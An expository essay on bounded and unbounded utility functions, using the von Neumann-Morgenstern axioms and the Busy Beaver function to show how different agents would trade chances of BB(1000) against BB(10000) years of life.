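# Bounded utility functions and the comparison of enormous finite payoffs

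## Utility, bounds and numbers too large to write out

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. Decision theorists usually give each possible outcome a number, its utility, and rank options by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. A utility function is the rule that assigns the numbers. It is bounded if its values never go above one fixed finite number or below another, though they may keep rising towards the upper limit. Choices among enormous payoffs reveal whether a person's utility function is bounded, but ordinary choices about money or health seldom do, because the stakes are too small for a limit to matter.

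A person must choose between an 80% chance of living BB(1000) years and a 79% chance of living BB(10000) years, with immediate death if the gamble fails. BB is the Busy Beaver function, a sequence of whole numbers that eventually outgrows any sequence a computer program can calculate. If years of life are what counts, the second offer is far better. It would still be better if its probability were cut to one in a trillion, because BB(10000) exceeds BB(1000) by a factor vastly greater than a trillion. A person who reasons this way therefore ends up exchanging a probable life of inconceivable length for almost certain death. But refusing the second offer at 79% is also strange, because she would be giving up an extension of life larger than any she could describe to avoid one extra chance in a hundred of dying. Both numbers are finite, so the difficulty does not come from the well-known puzzles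 about infinite value, but nobody can calculate the two numbers in order to compare them.

### Lotteries and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

In decision theory, a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Both offers above are lotteries. In a lottery over lifespans, any probability not assigned to a stated lifespan is the probability of immediate death.

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid down four axioms for an agent's preferences among lotteries. Completeness means that, of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C (A with probability p, C otherwise) is exactly as good as B. Independence means that an agent who prefers A to B also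 prefers a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C, whatever C is, and that the same holds for any other odds.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that for every agent who meets the four conditions, there is a utility function U such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher average utility. The function is unique up to scale and zero point. If U describes an agent, so does a·U + b for any positive a and any b, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. For lifespans, it is convenient to set the utility of immediate death to 0 and, if the function is bounded, its supremum to 1. The supremum is the smallest number that the function never exceeds, whether or not the function reaches it.

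Utilities describe a person's decisions. *VNM expected utility theory*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, warns against reading them as amounts of well-being. It gives the example of someone who will not exchange $100 for a 10% chance of $1,000. Her refusal implies only that, for her, U($100) is greater than 0.1·U($1,000) + 0.9·U($0), whatever her reasons. A bounded utility function therefore does not mean that someone would get bored with a very long life. She could enjoy her billionth year exactly as much as her first and still have a bounded function, if the risks she is willing to run for extra years shrink fast enough.

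Suppose an agent prefers BB(10000) years of life to BB(1000) years, and prefers both to death. Continuity then implies that some gamble between BB(10000) years and death, with a nonzero chance of death, is exactly as good as BB(1000) years for certain. So an agent who values the extra years at all must accept some added risk of death to get them, though the risk may be unimaginably small.

The LessWrong essay treats continuity as the weakest of the four axioms for this kind of reason. On a harsh reading, continuity requires a person who prefers green socks to red ones to be willing to give up some tiny chance of immortality for the green pair, and refusing does not seem irrational. In 1952, in work for the RAND Corporation, Melvin Hausner developed a theory that does without continuity. A Hausner agent ranks several utility functions by priority and uses a lower one only to break ties in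 those above it. Such an agent could prefer BB(10000) years to BB(1000) years when the chances are equal, yet never accept any added risk to get the larger number. The essay considers this a mild departure from von Neumann and Morgenstern, since the top function behaves almost exactly like an ordinary utility function and exact ties are rare in practice.

Independence also has critics. In the essay's example, a parent is indifferent between giving a car to her son and giving it to her daughter, but would rather flip a coin for it because that is fair. Independence implies that she should be indifferent to the coin flip as well. One can reply that "a car won by a fair toss" is a different outcome from "a car", but this conflicts with the proof of the theorem, which assumes that the agent does not care where the chances come from. The objection barely applies to the lifespan offers, because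 nobody else is competing for the years.

The four axioms do not determine whether U is bounded. The arguments that it must be bounded rely on lotteries with infinitely many possible outcomes, such as the St Petersburg gamble, or on endless series of bets.

### Bounded, capped and unbounded functions

The simplest unbounded function for lifespans is the number of years itself, U(t) = t. No change of units will make it bounded, since a·t + b has no upper limit either. A curve will do it, for instance

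U(t) = t / (t + 100),

which is 0 at death, one half at 100 years, three quarters at 300 years, and approaches 1 without reaching it. Squashing the scale in this way leaves the ranking of sure outcomes alone, because a longer life still gets a higher number. The ranking of lotteries changes. Compare 100 years for certain with a 50% chance of 300 years. Counted in years, the gamble is worth 150 and wins. On the squashed scale it is worth half of 0.75, or 0.375, and loses to the sure century at 0.5. So squashing an unbounded function does not tidy up a person's preferences. It replaces them with those of somebody more cautious.

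The quantity that captures the change is the indifference probability: the chance of the larger payoff that the agent values exactly as much as the smaller payoff for sure. If p is that chance, then p·U(larger) = U(smaller), since death contributes nothing, and so

p = U(smaller) / U(larger).

Under the squashed function, 100 years has utility 0.5 and 300 years has utility 0.75, so the agent will risk a certain 100 years for a chance at 300 only if the probability of success is above 0.5 / 0.75, or two thirds. It takes the gamble at 70% and refuses it at 60%. Dividing the two utilities gives the right threshold only because death has utility zero. If death had some other utility, one would subtract it from both numbers before dividing, and the threshold would be the same.

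The same ratio covers cases in which the smaller payoff is itself uncertain. An agent with an 80% chance of the smaller payoff should accept the larger one at any chance above 80% times the indifference probability. Only the ratio of the two chances counts, so cutting both of them in half leaves the decision as it was. (This is independence at work: cutting both in half amounts to mixing both lotteries with death.)

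Some bounded functions are capped, meaning that they stop rising after some point. An agent whose utility is proportional to years of life up to 1,000 and constant after that is indifferent between 1,000 years and 10,000. The function t / (t + 100) is also bounded, but it never stops rising, so an agent with this utility function always prefers the longer life when the chances are equal. The table gives the indifference probabilities for some lifespans of fairly ordinary length.

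| Sure lifespan against longer one | U(t) = t | Capped at 1,000 years | U(t) = t / (t + 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 against 300 years | 33.3% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 1,000 against 10,000 years | 10% | 100% | 91.8% |
| 10,000 against 1,000,000 years | 1% | 100% | 99.0% |

An agent who values a life by its number of years will accept a hundredth of the chance for a life a hundred times longer, however long a life she starts with. An agent with the capped function will take no risk to live beyond 1,000 years. An agent with the ever-rising function will still give up some of her chance for a longer life, but the share shrinks as the lives get longer. She would give up about 8% of it to go from 1,000 years to 10,000, about 1% to go from 10,000 years to a million, and a fraction too small for anyone to write out as a decimal to go from BB(1000) years to BB(10000).

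Suppose any bounded utility function has a supremum of 1 and some sure payoff has utility u. A chance of less than u of winning a prize is then worth less than u, so the agent turns it down however large the prize. With t / (t + 100), an agent offered a sure century will not trade it for a chance below 50% of any lifespan. That sounds extreme, but it results from the choice of constant. If we replace the 100 with a million years, the sure century has a utility of about 0.0001, and the agent will prefer a one in 9,000 chance of a long enough life. Knowing that a utility function is bounded therefore tells us little about how someone will behave with ordinary stakes, which depends on where the curve bends.

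With an unbounded utility function, by contrast, for any sure payoff and any positive probability, however small, some finite prize makes the gamble better. This is true even when returns diminish. An agent whose utility is the base-10 logarithm of t + 1, where t is her lifespan in years, values every tenfold increase in lifespan about as much as the last. She is quite cautious about ordinary lifespans, but she will give up a sure century for a one-in-a-million chance of living slightly more than 10^2,004,321 years. That number has about two million digits, which would fit in a few printed books, and it is tiny by the standards of the Busy Beaver function.

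### Two senses of "coherent"

Whether a bounded utility function gives coherent advice depends on what "coherent" means. In the narrow sense, an agent is coherent if its preferences obey the axioms, and anyone who maximises the average of a bounded function obeys all four. Averages are real numbers, so they can always be ranked, which gives completeness and transitivity. They change smoothly as the probabilities change, which gives continuity. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion narrows the gap between their averages without reversing it, which gives independence. The bound interferes with none of this, and it helps when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, because the average of bounded numbers always exists.

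But the narrow sense permits choices that few people would want to make. An agent whose utility stops increasing at thirty years of life would take thirty years for certain over a thousand years with a one-in-a-million risk of dying at once, and she would violate no axiom.

In the more demanding sense, a utility function is coherent if it fits the preferences a person endorses on reflection, after seeing what they commit her to in other cases. The theorem cannot guarantee this fit, because it takes her preferences as given and only encodes them. Most of the dispute about bounded utility and enormous payoffs is about this sense of coherence.

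In a passage that *VNM expected utility theory* quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, writes that he loves life "without limit or upper bound". He says that for no finite N would he prefer an 80.0001% chance of living N years to an 80% chance of living for ever together with a 0.0001% chance of living a googolplex (10^(10^100)) years. Suppose his utility function were bounded, with endless life at its supremum of 1 and ever longer finite lives approaching that value. As N grew, the value of the 80.0001% chance of N years would approach 0.800001. The alternative would stay at 0.8 plus 0.000001 times the utility of a googolplex years, which is slightly less. For some N he would therefore have to prefer the N years, and he says he never would, so a bounded function of that shape does not fit him. The essay suggests that he may rank immortality above all finite lives in Hausner's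 manner, which would explain the preference but violate continuity.

The utility function doesn't always have to change when it conflicts with a person's judgment. She cannot picture a million years, so it is unclear whether her sense of what BB(1000) years would be worth reflects anything. On reflection, she may drop the judgment instead, and one can only decide case by case which of the two to revise.

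### Up-arrows and the Busy Beaver function

The numbers in these cases can be far too large for ordinary notation. The computer scientist Donald Knuth devised up-arrow notation, which can express larger ones. A single arrow is exponentiation, so 10↑3 is 1,000. A double arrow is repeated exponentiation, so 10↑↑3 (also typed as 10^^3) is 10^(10^10), or 1 followed by ten billion zeros. Then 10↑↑4 is 1 followed by 10↑↑3 zeros, and a googolplex lies between the two. A triple arrow repeats the double one, so 10↑↑↑3 is 10↑↑(10↑↑10), a tower of tens whose height is 10↑↑10. More arrows can be added in the same way. All these numbers are computable, in the sense that a short program would print any of them given enough time and paper.

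The Busy Beaver function is a different kind of function, defined using Turing machines, which are idealised computers that work on an endless tape of squares, each holding a 0 or a 1. A machine reads one square at a time and is always in one of n states. For each combination of state and symbol, it has either a rule for what to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next, or an instruction to halt. For any n there are finitely many such machines, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's survey *The Busy Beaver Frontier* (2020) gives the number as (4n + 1)^(2n). Some of these machines halt when started on a tape of zeros, and BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any of those takes. The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the function in 1962.

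The two-state winner has these rules. In state A, if it reads 0, it writes 1, moves right and goes to B; if it reads 1, it leaves the 1, moves left and goes to B. In state B, if it reads 0, it writes 1, moves left and goes to A; if it reads 1, it halts. It moves back and forth, leaves four 1s on the tape and halts at the sixth step, and anyone can check this on paper. No two-state machine that halts takes more steps, so BB(2) = 6.

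The known values of the Busy Beaver function are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. Radó and his student Shen Lin established the first three in the 1960s, and Allen Brady established the fourth in 1983. Aaronson (2024) recounts in *BusyBeaver(5) is now known to be 47,176,870* that Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, and that the difficulty was to show that every five-state machine that runs longer never halts. There are 16,679,880,978,201 five-state machines, though symmetries reduce the effective number. An online collaboration called bbchallenge completed the proof in 2024, and the Coq proof checker verified it. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly digest of the field, the ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing accepted the bbchallenge paper for its 2026 meeting.

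Nobody knows BB(6). The best lower bound as of November 2026, in BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, is

BB(6) > 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10,

which a pseudonymous contributor called mxdys established in June 2025. One reads it from the right. The number 10↑↑8.10 lies between a tower of eight tens and a tower of nine (the fraction belongs to an extension of the notation). Build a tower of tens of that height, and then another tower whose height is the number just obtained. The record from 2022 was a little over 10↑↑15, and even that, Quanta Magazine (2025) remarks, has too many digits for anyone to write it out with one digit on every atom in the cosmos. The exact value may stay out of reach. One six-state machine, Antihydra, repeatedly applies a simple arithmetical rule to a number, starting from 8, and halts only if the odd results ever come to outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. To settle BB(6)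 somebody must show whether that happens, and the problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to resolve for decades.

BB grows too fast for any computable function to stay above it. If a program could compute, for each n, a number f(n) at least as large as BB(n), then a program could also determine whether any given n-state machine ever halts. It would run the machine for f(n) steps, and a machine still running after that would never halt. But Alan Turing proved that no program can solve this "halting problem" for all machines.

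Aaronson also gives a different argument, which shows that BB eventually stays above every computable function. If a machine with c states computes a function f, a larger machine can write n on the tape, compute f(n), and then idle for f(n)² steps before halting. Writing n takes only about log n states, so for large n the larger machine has far fewer than n states, and it runs for more than f(n) steps. Since BB never decreases, BB(n) is larger than f(n) from some point on. This holds even if f(n) is 10↑↑n, or 10 followed by n arrows and another 10. Aaronson reports that BB(18) already exceeds Graham's number, which is built in stages, with the number from each stage setting how many up-arrows the next stage uses.

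These results concern growth in the long run, and the two offers turn on the gap between two particular values. Here proof lags behind expectation. That BB(n + 1) is greater than BB(n) is easy: add a state to the winning machine that wastes one step. Everyone expects the jump to be colossal, but as of 2020 Aaronson knew of no stronger result that holds for every pair of neighbours. For values further apart there is a theorem of Amir Ben-Amram and Holger Petersen from 2002. For any computable function f there is a constant c such that, for all n,

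BB(n + 8⌈n / log₂ n⌉ + c) > f(BB(n)),

where the brackets mean rounding up. The idea is to pack a description of the n-state champion into a machine with only slightly more states, which can then simulate the champion, count its steps and apply f to the count. For n = 1000 the middle term is 808, so BB(1808 + c) exceeds f(BB(1000)). That leaves 8,192 states for the constant before one reaches BB(10000). The theorem as Aaronson states it gives no value for c, but this is ample room for a simple f, considering that people have fitted a search through all the proofs of set theory into a few hundred states. It is safe to assume that BB(10000) is larger than 10↑↑BB(1000), a tower of tens with BB(1000) storeys.

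That search through proofs bears directly on BB(1000). ZFC, or Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice, is the standard foundation of mathematics. ZF is the same theory without that axiom, and the two prove the same statements about whether machines halt. A machine can be built to list every proof in ZF and halt if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts. But ZF cannot prove this, because by Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose the machine has n states. If ZF could prove "BB(n) = k" for some particular k, it could also prove that the machine never halts, by checking that it is still running after k steps. So if ZF is consistent, it cannot prove the value of BB(n).

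The fewer states such a machine needs, the earlier the unprovable values begin. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, built the first explicit machine of this general type, with 7,910 states. Stefan O'Rear reduced the count to 748 within the same month. As of late October 2026, the smallest machine listed on BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* page has 215 states. Aaronson guesses that even the value of BB(20) can't be proved in ZF.

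It has therefore been known since 2016 that ZFC, if it is consistent, proves no statement of the form "BB(1000) = k". By the same argument, ZFC cannot prove any upper bound on BB(1000) that one could write down or compute. BB(1000) is still a definite, finite whole number, since each thousand-state machine either halts or does not. ZFC also proves that BB(10000) is larger, because idle states can be added to a thousand-state machine. A person weighing the two offers can thus be certain which life is longer and can put lower limits on both, but she cannot do any calculation that needs the actual number of years.

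## A chance of BB(1000) years against a chance of BB(10000) years

Many choices between the two lifespans need no such calculation. Suppose someone offers the person "half of BB(1000) years or a fifth of BB(10000) years". If the fractions apply to the years, she is certain to live for whichever period she chooses. Anyone who wants a longer life should then take the fifth of BB(10000) years, and a far smaller fraction than a fifth would not change that. If the fractions apply to the chances, she is choosing between a 50% chance of BB(1000) years and a 20% chance of BB(10000) years, and she dies at once if she is unlucky. That choice depends on her utility function.

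### Dividing the years

Division makes little difference to very large numbers. Dividing 10↑↑4 by a googol (10^100) removes only 100 of its 10↑↑3 zeros. Dividing it by a googolplex removes 10^100 zeros, but the number of zeros left still has ten billion digits. In *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, Aaronson recalls telling a journalist that 10↑↑10,000,000 grains of sand would fill about 10↑↑10,000,000 copies of the observable universe. A reader asked whether this was a typing error, since it seemed to leave one grain for each universe. The remark was a joke, but it was accurate, because 10↑↑10,000,000 is still the best short approximation to the result of dividing that number by the number of grains that fit into a universe.

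To apply this to the two lifespans, we need to know that BB(10000) is far enough above BB(1000). The theorem about such gaps that Ben-Amram and Petersen proved in *Improved Bounds for Functions Related to Busy Beavers* (2002) contains a constant of unknown size. An older and weaker result is more useful here because all its constants are known. Ben-Amram, Julstrom and Zwick (1996), in *A Note on Busy Beavers and Other Creatures*, define num(n) as the longest unbroken run of 1s that an n-state machine can leave on an otherwise blank tape when it halts. They prove that

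BB(n) < num(3n + 6).

The proof first limits how long a halting machine can run. Let s be the largest number of squares that any halting n-state machine uses. A halting machine can never have the same state, head position and tape symbols twice, because it would then repeat itself forever. There are at most n·s·2^s combinations of these, so BB(n) is at most n·s·2^s, which is less than 3^s for all but the smallest machines.

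Ben-Amram and colleagues then build a machine with 3n + 6 states that leaves at least 3^s ones. It simulates the n-state machine that uses the most tape, using every other square and writing a 1 in each square between to record how far it has travelled. When the simulation ends, the machine reads the marked stretch as a number m. It sets a count r to 1, replaces r with 3r + 4 a total of m times, and adds 2, which gives 3^(m+1). This last stage takes seven states.

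For n = 1000, the theorem puts BB(1000) below num(3006). Now take the machine that leaves num(3006) ones and attach another that reads this run of ones as a number and computes some function f of it. If the attached machine has at most 6,994 states, the pair has at most 10,000. It follows that

BB(10000) ≥ f(BB(1000))

for every never-decreasing f that a machine of 6,994 states can compute in this way. Since a power of 3 took seven states, there is plenty of room for squaring, for exponentials of exponentials, and for 10↑↑m. So the tower of tens with BB(1000) storeys really does lie below BB(10000). A cruder bound would not have been enough. Julstrom had shown in 1992 that BB(n) is less than the number of 1s that some machine with 20n states can leave, and for n = 1000 that already takes 20,000 states.

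Let D be any number that a person could write out in digits or up-arrows. D is smaller than BB(1000), since even BB(18) exceeds Graham's number. D times BB(1000) is therefore less than the square of BB(1000), which is less than BB(10000), so BB(10000)/D is larger than BB(1000). The quotient is still roughly a power tower of BB(1000) tens or more, because dividing such a tower by D barely changes its height.

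The exceptions are divisors defined with the Busy Beaver function itself. Aaronson's 2020 survey, for example, contains no proof that half of BB(10000) years is longer than BB(9999) years. Ben-Amram and colleagues show that, for any computable f, BB(n + 1) exceeds f(BB(n)) for infinitely many n, which leaves open whether 9,999 is one of them. *More on Higher Order Busy Beaver Functions* (2025) adds that if the ratio of f(BB(n)) to BB(n + 1) approaches a limit, the limit is 0, but this does not settle any particular case either. Fast growth alone does not rule out small steps. The function BB(n/2), with n/2 rounded down, outgrows every computable function, yet it takes each of its values twice in a row.

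Even a quadrillionth of BB(10000) years is longer than BB(1000) years. If both lifespans are certain, every agent whose utility keeps rising with lifespan, whether bounded or not, therefore prefers the former. Only an agent whose utility stops rising by BB(1000) years would be indifferent.

### Dividing the chance

An agent whose utility is the number of years values a 20% chance of BB(10000) years the same as a guaranteed fifth of BB(10000) years. Agents with other utility functions can value the two very differently, as four examples show.

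One agent simply counts years, so U(t) = t. Another has U(t) = log₁₀(t + 1), the slow-growing but unbounded function from the previous section. A third has

U(t) = 1 − exp(−t/τ), with τ = 10^100 years,

where exp(x) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. This function has a supremum of 1 and reaches 63% of it at τ years. At 100 times τ it falls short of 1 by about 4 parts in 10^44. The last agent has U = n/(n + 1000), where n is the Busy Beaver index of her lifespan, meaning the largest n for which BB(n) is no greater than the number of years (or 0 if she lives less than a year). This function is also bounded, with a supremum of 1, but it rises so slowly that BB(1000) years gets only half of that.

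Each agent now has a 50% chance of BB(1000) years and can trade it for a 40% or a 20% chance of BB(10000) years. An agent should accept any chance above half her indifference probability.

| Utility function | Indifference probability | Chance she needs in place of 50% | Offer of 40% | Offer of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | practically 0 | practically 0 | accepts | accepts |
| log₁₀(t + 1) | practically 0 | practically 0 | accepts | accepts |
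| 1 − exp(−t/10^100) | practically 1 | practically 50% | refuses | refuses |
| n/(n + 1000) | 0.55 | 27.5% | accepts | refuses |

For the agent who counts years, the indifference probability is BB(1000)/BB(10000), which is too small to write out. Taking logarithms doesn't help, because BB(10000) is larger than 3^BB(1000). Its base-10 logarithm is therefore larger than 0.477 times BB(1000), while the logarithm of BB(1000) is minute compared with BB(1000). If BB(1000) were only a googol, the ratio of the logarithms would be below 1 in 10^97.

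The agent with the exponential function values both lifespans at almost exactly 1. Her indifference probability is about 1 − exp(−BB(1000)/10^100), so she refuses to exchange a 50% chance of BB(1000) years for a 49.9999% chance of BB(10000) years. She would refuse even if the exchange reduced her chance by only a quadrillionth. But she would exchange a guaranteed BB(1000) years for a guaranteed quadrillionth of BB(10000) years.

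For the agent with the index function, BB(1000) years has utility 1000/2000, or 0.5, and BB(10000) years has utility 10000/11000, or about 0.909. She is therefore indifferent between BB(1000) years for certain and a 0.5/0.909, or 55%, chance of BB(10000) years. Her existing 50% chance of BB(1000) years is worth 0.25 to her, so she would exchange it for a 40% chance of the longer life, worth 0.364, but not for a 20% chance, worth 0.182. She would also exchange an 80% chance of BB(1000) years for a 79% chance of BB(10000) years, because she needs only a 44% chance, whereas the agent with the exponential function would refuse.

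The result for the logarithm holds for almost any unbounded function a person could propose. Suppose U never decreases, has no upper limit, and is simple enough that a short program can compute it. For each lifespan of m years, let f(m) be the shortest lifespan whose utility is at least a googol times U(m). A program can find f(m) by trying one lifespan after another, and the search always ends because U has no upper limit. If the program fits into 6,994 states, then BB(10000) is at least f(BB(1000)). The longer life therefore has at least a googol times the utility of the shorter one, and the indifference probability is at most 10^−100. Square roots, logarithms of logarithms, and the number of times one must take the logarithm to reach 1 all give this bound.

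An agent can prefer a sure BB(1000) years to a small chance of BB(10000) years even if her utility function is unbounded. Suppose her utility for living BB(n) years is n, a function that no program can compute for every lifespan. She would be indifferent between a sure BB(1000) years and a 1000/10000, or 10%, chance of BB(10000) years, so she would turn down a 5% chance.

### Where the function levels off

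The two bounded functions in the table give different answers because they level off at different lifespans. The exponential one is nearly flat long before BB(1000) years, but it behaves differently below 10^100 years. For lifespans much shorter than τ, 1 − exp(−t/τ) is almost exactly t/τ, so the agent chooses like someone who maximizes expected years of life. She will trade a certain 100 years for a slightly more than 1% chance of 10,000 years.

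Raising τ to another number that can be written in digits or arrows changes nothing, because BB(1000) is larger. If τ is BB(1000) years, however, BB(1000) years has a utility of 0.632 and BB(10000) years has a utility of practically 1. The agent then needs a 31.6% chance of BB(10000) years to give up her 50% chance of BB(1000) years, so she accepts 40% and refuses 20%, as the agent with the index function does. If τ is BB(5000) years, BB(1000) years is worth almost nothing compared with BB(10000) years, and she will accept a one-in-a-trillion chance of the longer life. Her utility function is still bounded, but with these two lifespans she is as willing to risk death as the person who counts years.

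The constant in the index function has a similar effect, because the choice depends on how much of the function's rise remains beyond BB(1000) years. With n/(n + 100) in place of n/(n + 1000), the indifference probability rises to 0.918 and the agent refuses both the 40% and the 20% chance. With n/(n + 10,000), it falls to 0.182 and she accepts both.

We can also infer something about an agent's utility function from her choices. If she exchanges a 50% chance of BB(1000) years for a 20% chance of BB(10000) years, her indifference probability is below 0.4. If her utility is bounded with a supremum of 1, BB(1000) years must then have a utility below 0.4, so more than three fifths of the utility she could get from a longer life lies beyond BB(1000) years. If she instead refuses to exchange the 50% chance even for a 40% chance of BB(10000) years, BB(1000) years gives her at least four fifths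 of the utility of BB(10000) years.

Perhaps the most practical way for a person to examine her own preferences is to ask herself for the smallest chance of the longer life that she would accept. This doesn't require her to picture BB(1000) years, which she can't do. I don't expect anyone to give a precise number, but knowing whether it is near 0, near 1 or somewhere in the middle rules out most of the candidates.

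### A penny for a longer life

In *The Lifespan Dilemma*, Yudkowsky imagines a person who has an 80% chance of living 10↑↑3 years and a 20% chance of dying within the hour. For one penny, a tempter offers her 10↑↑4 years instead, with a very slightly lower chance of getting them. The essay repeats such trades many times, and a later section covers the results. Suppose instead that the tempter keeps the chance at 80% and asks only for the penny.

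Whether she pays depends on how much she values a penny. One way to measure this is by the risk she would take to get one. Suppose she would accept an extra one-in-a-billion risk of losing her long life in return for a penny, as someone who values her life at $10 million would. Then she should pay if the utility of 10↑↑4 years exceeds that of 10↑↑3 years by more than one part in a billion.

The agent who counts years pays the penny. The agent with the logarithmic function also pays, because, as Yudkowsky points out, the logarithm of the lifespan rises from ten billion to 10^10,000,000,000. The agent with the exponential function prefers the longer life by only about exp(−10^9,999,999,900) in utility, so she keeps her penny. The agent with the index function would be indifferent even if the exchange were free, because both lifespans lie between BB(5) and BB(6) and so have the same index, 5,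 and the same utility.

Some people find it absurd to refuse. The usual defence of a bounded function is that it stops the agent from gambling away a good life for a tiny chance of a better one. Paying here would not be such a gamble, because her chance of survival is the same either way. She would be keeping a coin that she might not bother to pick up from the pavement and turning down an extension that dwarfs her original lifespan.

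Defenders of bounded functions can reply that she refuses only because she cares so little about the difference. If she would pay the penny on reflection, an exponential function with τ = 10^100 years does not describe her, but one that levels off later may. With τ = 10↑↑5 years, for instance, 10↑↑4 years has vastly more utility than 10↑↑3 years, so she would pay.

It also matters what she could do with the penny. Suppose it would buy her a moment's pleasure that she values as much as one more second of life. If she is about to die, her utility is close to 0, where the exponential function is steepest, and the second adds about 3 × 10^−108. If she survives for 10↑↑3 years, it adds far less. A 20% chance of gaining 3 × 10^−108 is worth far more to her than the step from 10↑↑3 to 10↑↑4 years, so she keeps the penny. She would pay if the tempter collected it only from survivors, because 10↑↑4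 years without the penny is better than 10↑↑3 years with it. She refuses because she would also lose the penny if she were about to die, and would then get nothing in return.

Still, making the function level off at a longer lifespan only postpones the refusal. In the LessWrong discussion *If you truly have a bounded utility function*, one contributor objects that a bounded function can give significant weight to further years "only" up to a point, after which little utility is left to gain. For any bounded function, there is some lifespan beyond which an 80% chance of all the remaining gain, however many years it covers, is worth less than a penny.

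A person might insist that she would pay the penny at every N, provided the new lifespan was long enough. If losing the penny always lowers her utility by the same amount, her utility must rise by at least that amount infinitely many times, so it has no upper limit. But then she would also exchange a sure BB(1000) years for a one-in-a-trillion chance of some longer finite lifespan, so she can't consistently pay the penny at every N and refuse every such gamble. Her judgment about the penny seems less secure than her judgment about the gamble, because it relies on her sense of how much better 10↑↑4 years would be than 10↑↑3. Nobody has a clear idea of either lifespan, whereas she understands quite well what it means to be almost certain to die.

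## Bounded functions that still separate BB(1000) from BB(10000)

The index function n/(n + 1000) is bounded but still clearly separates BB(1000) years from BB(10000) years. The same construction can separate any lifespans a person wants to tell apart.

### Placing the rises

Choose a list of lifespans x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, each longer than the one before, and call them levels. Give them positive weights w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on that add up to 1. Let U(t) be the total weight of the levels that a life of t years reaches, so that

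U(xₖ) = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ.

Utility then rises by wₖ at level xₖ and never exceeds 1, however far apart the levels are. In the index function, the levels are BB(1), BB(2), BB(3) and so on, and BB(n) has weight 1000/((n + 999)(n + 1000)).

A person can also derive her utilities from the risks she is willing to take. Suppose she is indifferent between a sure BB(1000) years and a 70% chance of BB(10000) years, and between a sure BB(10000) years and a 90% chance of BB(100000) years, and that years beyond BB(100000) add no utility. If BB(100000) years has utility 1, then BB(10000) years has utility 0.9 and BB(1000) years has 0.7 times 0.9, or 0.63. The weights, which are the utility added at each step, are therefore 0.63, 0.27 and 0.10. She could continue the list forever, provided that the product of all her indifference probabilities stays above some positive number. If the product shrank to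 0, BB(1000) years would have utility 0.

A function of this kind is flat between levels, so the agent is indifferent between many different lifespans. She can fix this by taking 99% of the function and adding 1% of t/(t + 100). A longer life then always has higher utility, and her 70% becomes 70.3%.

### How many levels can matter

Suppose that m levels each add at least δ to utility. A life that reaches all of them has a utility of at least mδ. Since utility never exceeds 1, m is at most 1/δ. For example, at most ten levels can each add a tenth or more. The same limit applies if we divide the lifespans into stretches and count those that add at least δ.

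The index function stays well within this limit. Each row of the table below multiplies the index by ten, and the last column gives the lowest chance of that row's lifespan that the agent would accept in exchange for a guaranteed lifespan from the row above.

| Lifespan in years | Utility | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|
| BB(10^3) | 0.500 | |
| BB(10^4) | 0.909 | 55.0% |
| BB(10^5) | 0.990 | 91.8% |
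| BB(10^6) | 0.999 | 99.1% |

This agent will still trade an 80% chance of BB(10^4) years for a 79% chance of BB(10^5) years, because she needs only a 73.5% chance to accept. But she will not trade an 80% chance of BB(10^5) years for a 79% chance of BB(10^6) years, because she needs 79.3%. Anyone who thought it absurd to refuse BB(10000) years to keep one percentage point of probability will probably find this refusal just as absurd.

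She can postpone the near-tie by leaving more utility for longer lives. The shortfall at t is the distance between U(t) and its supremum. If she replaces every shortfall with its square root, the shortfall at BB(10^6) years rises from 0.001 to about 0.03, and she accepts the 79% chance. She can repeat this as often as she likes, so no bounded function approaches its supremum more slowly than all others, but the near-tie always returns at some longer lifespan.

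### What an ordinary life is then worth

An 80-year life has a Busy Beaver index of 3, because BB(3) is 21 and BB(4) is 107. Its utility under the index function is 3/1003, or about 0.003. The agent would therefore exchange a guaranteed 80 years for a 0.6% chance of BB(1000) years, accepting a 99.4% risk of immediate death. Unlike an agent with an unbounded function, she would not give up the 80 years for less than a 0.3% chance of any prize, however large. But few people would want to accept odds close to that limit.

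She is also indifferent between living 21 years and living 106, since both have index 3. That is easy to fix, because she doesn't have to use Busy Beaver numbers as the levels for ordinary lives. The low utility of 80 years is harder to fix, because the weights add up to 1, so giving more weight to distant levels leaves less for nearer ones. If she replaces the constant 1000 with a million, BB(10^6) years has a utility of only 0.5, and the near-tie moves to much larger payoffs. An 80-year life then has a utility of three millionths, and she would give it up for slightly more than a six-in-a-million chance of BB(10^6) years.

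Suppose instead that she gives half of the total weight to ordinary lifespans, with

U(t) = ½ · t/(t + 100) + ½ · n/(n + 1000),

where n is again the index of t. An 80-year life now has a utility of 0.22, BB(1000) years has 0.75 and BB(10000) years has 0.95. She needs a 30% chance of BB(1000) years to give up the 80 years, and a 79% chance of BB(10000) years to give up a sure BB(1000). The first figure was 0.6% and the second was 55%, so she has become more cautious about both exchanges.

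Multiplying indifference probabilities along a list of lifespans quantifies the conflict. If she goes from 80 years to x₁, then to x₂ and so on, the product of her indifference probabilities is U(80) divided by the utility of the last lifespan, so it is never below U(80). Suppose she won't risk a sure 80 years for less than an even chance of a longer life, however long. With an ever-rising function, U(80) must then be at least 0.5. Each step for which she would give up a fifth or more of her chance multiplies the product by 0.8 or less. Three such steps bring it to at most 0.512 and a fourth would bring it to at most 0.41, so there can be no more than three of them above 80 years. The index function, with U(80) at 0.003, allows up to 26.

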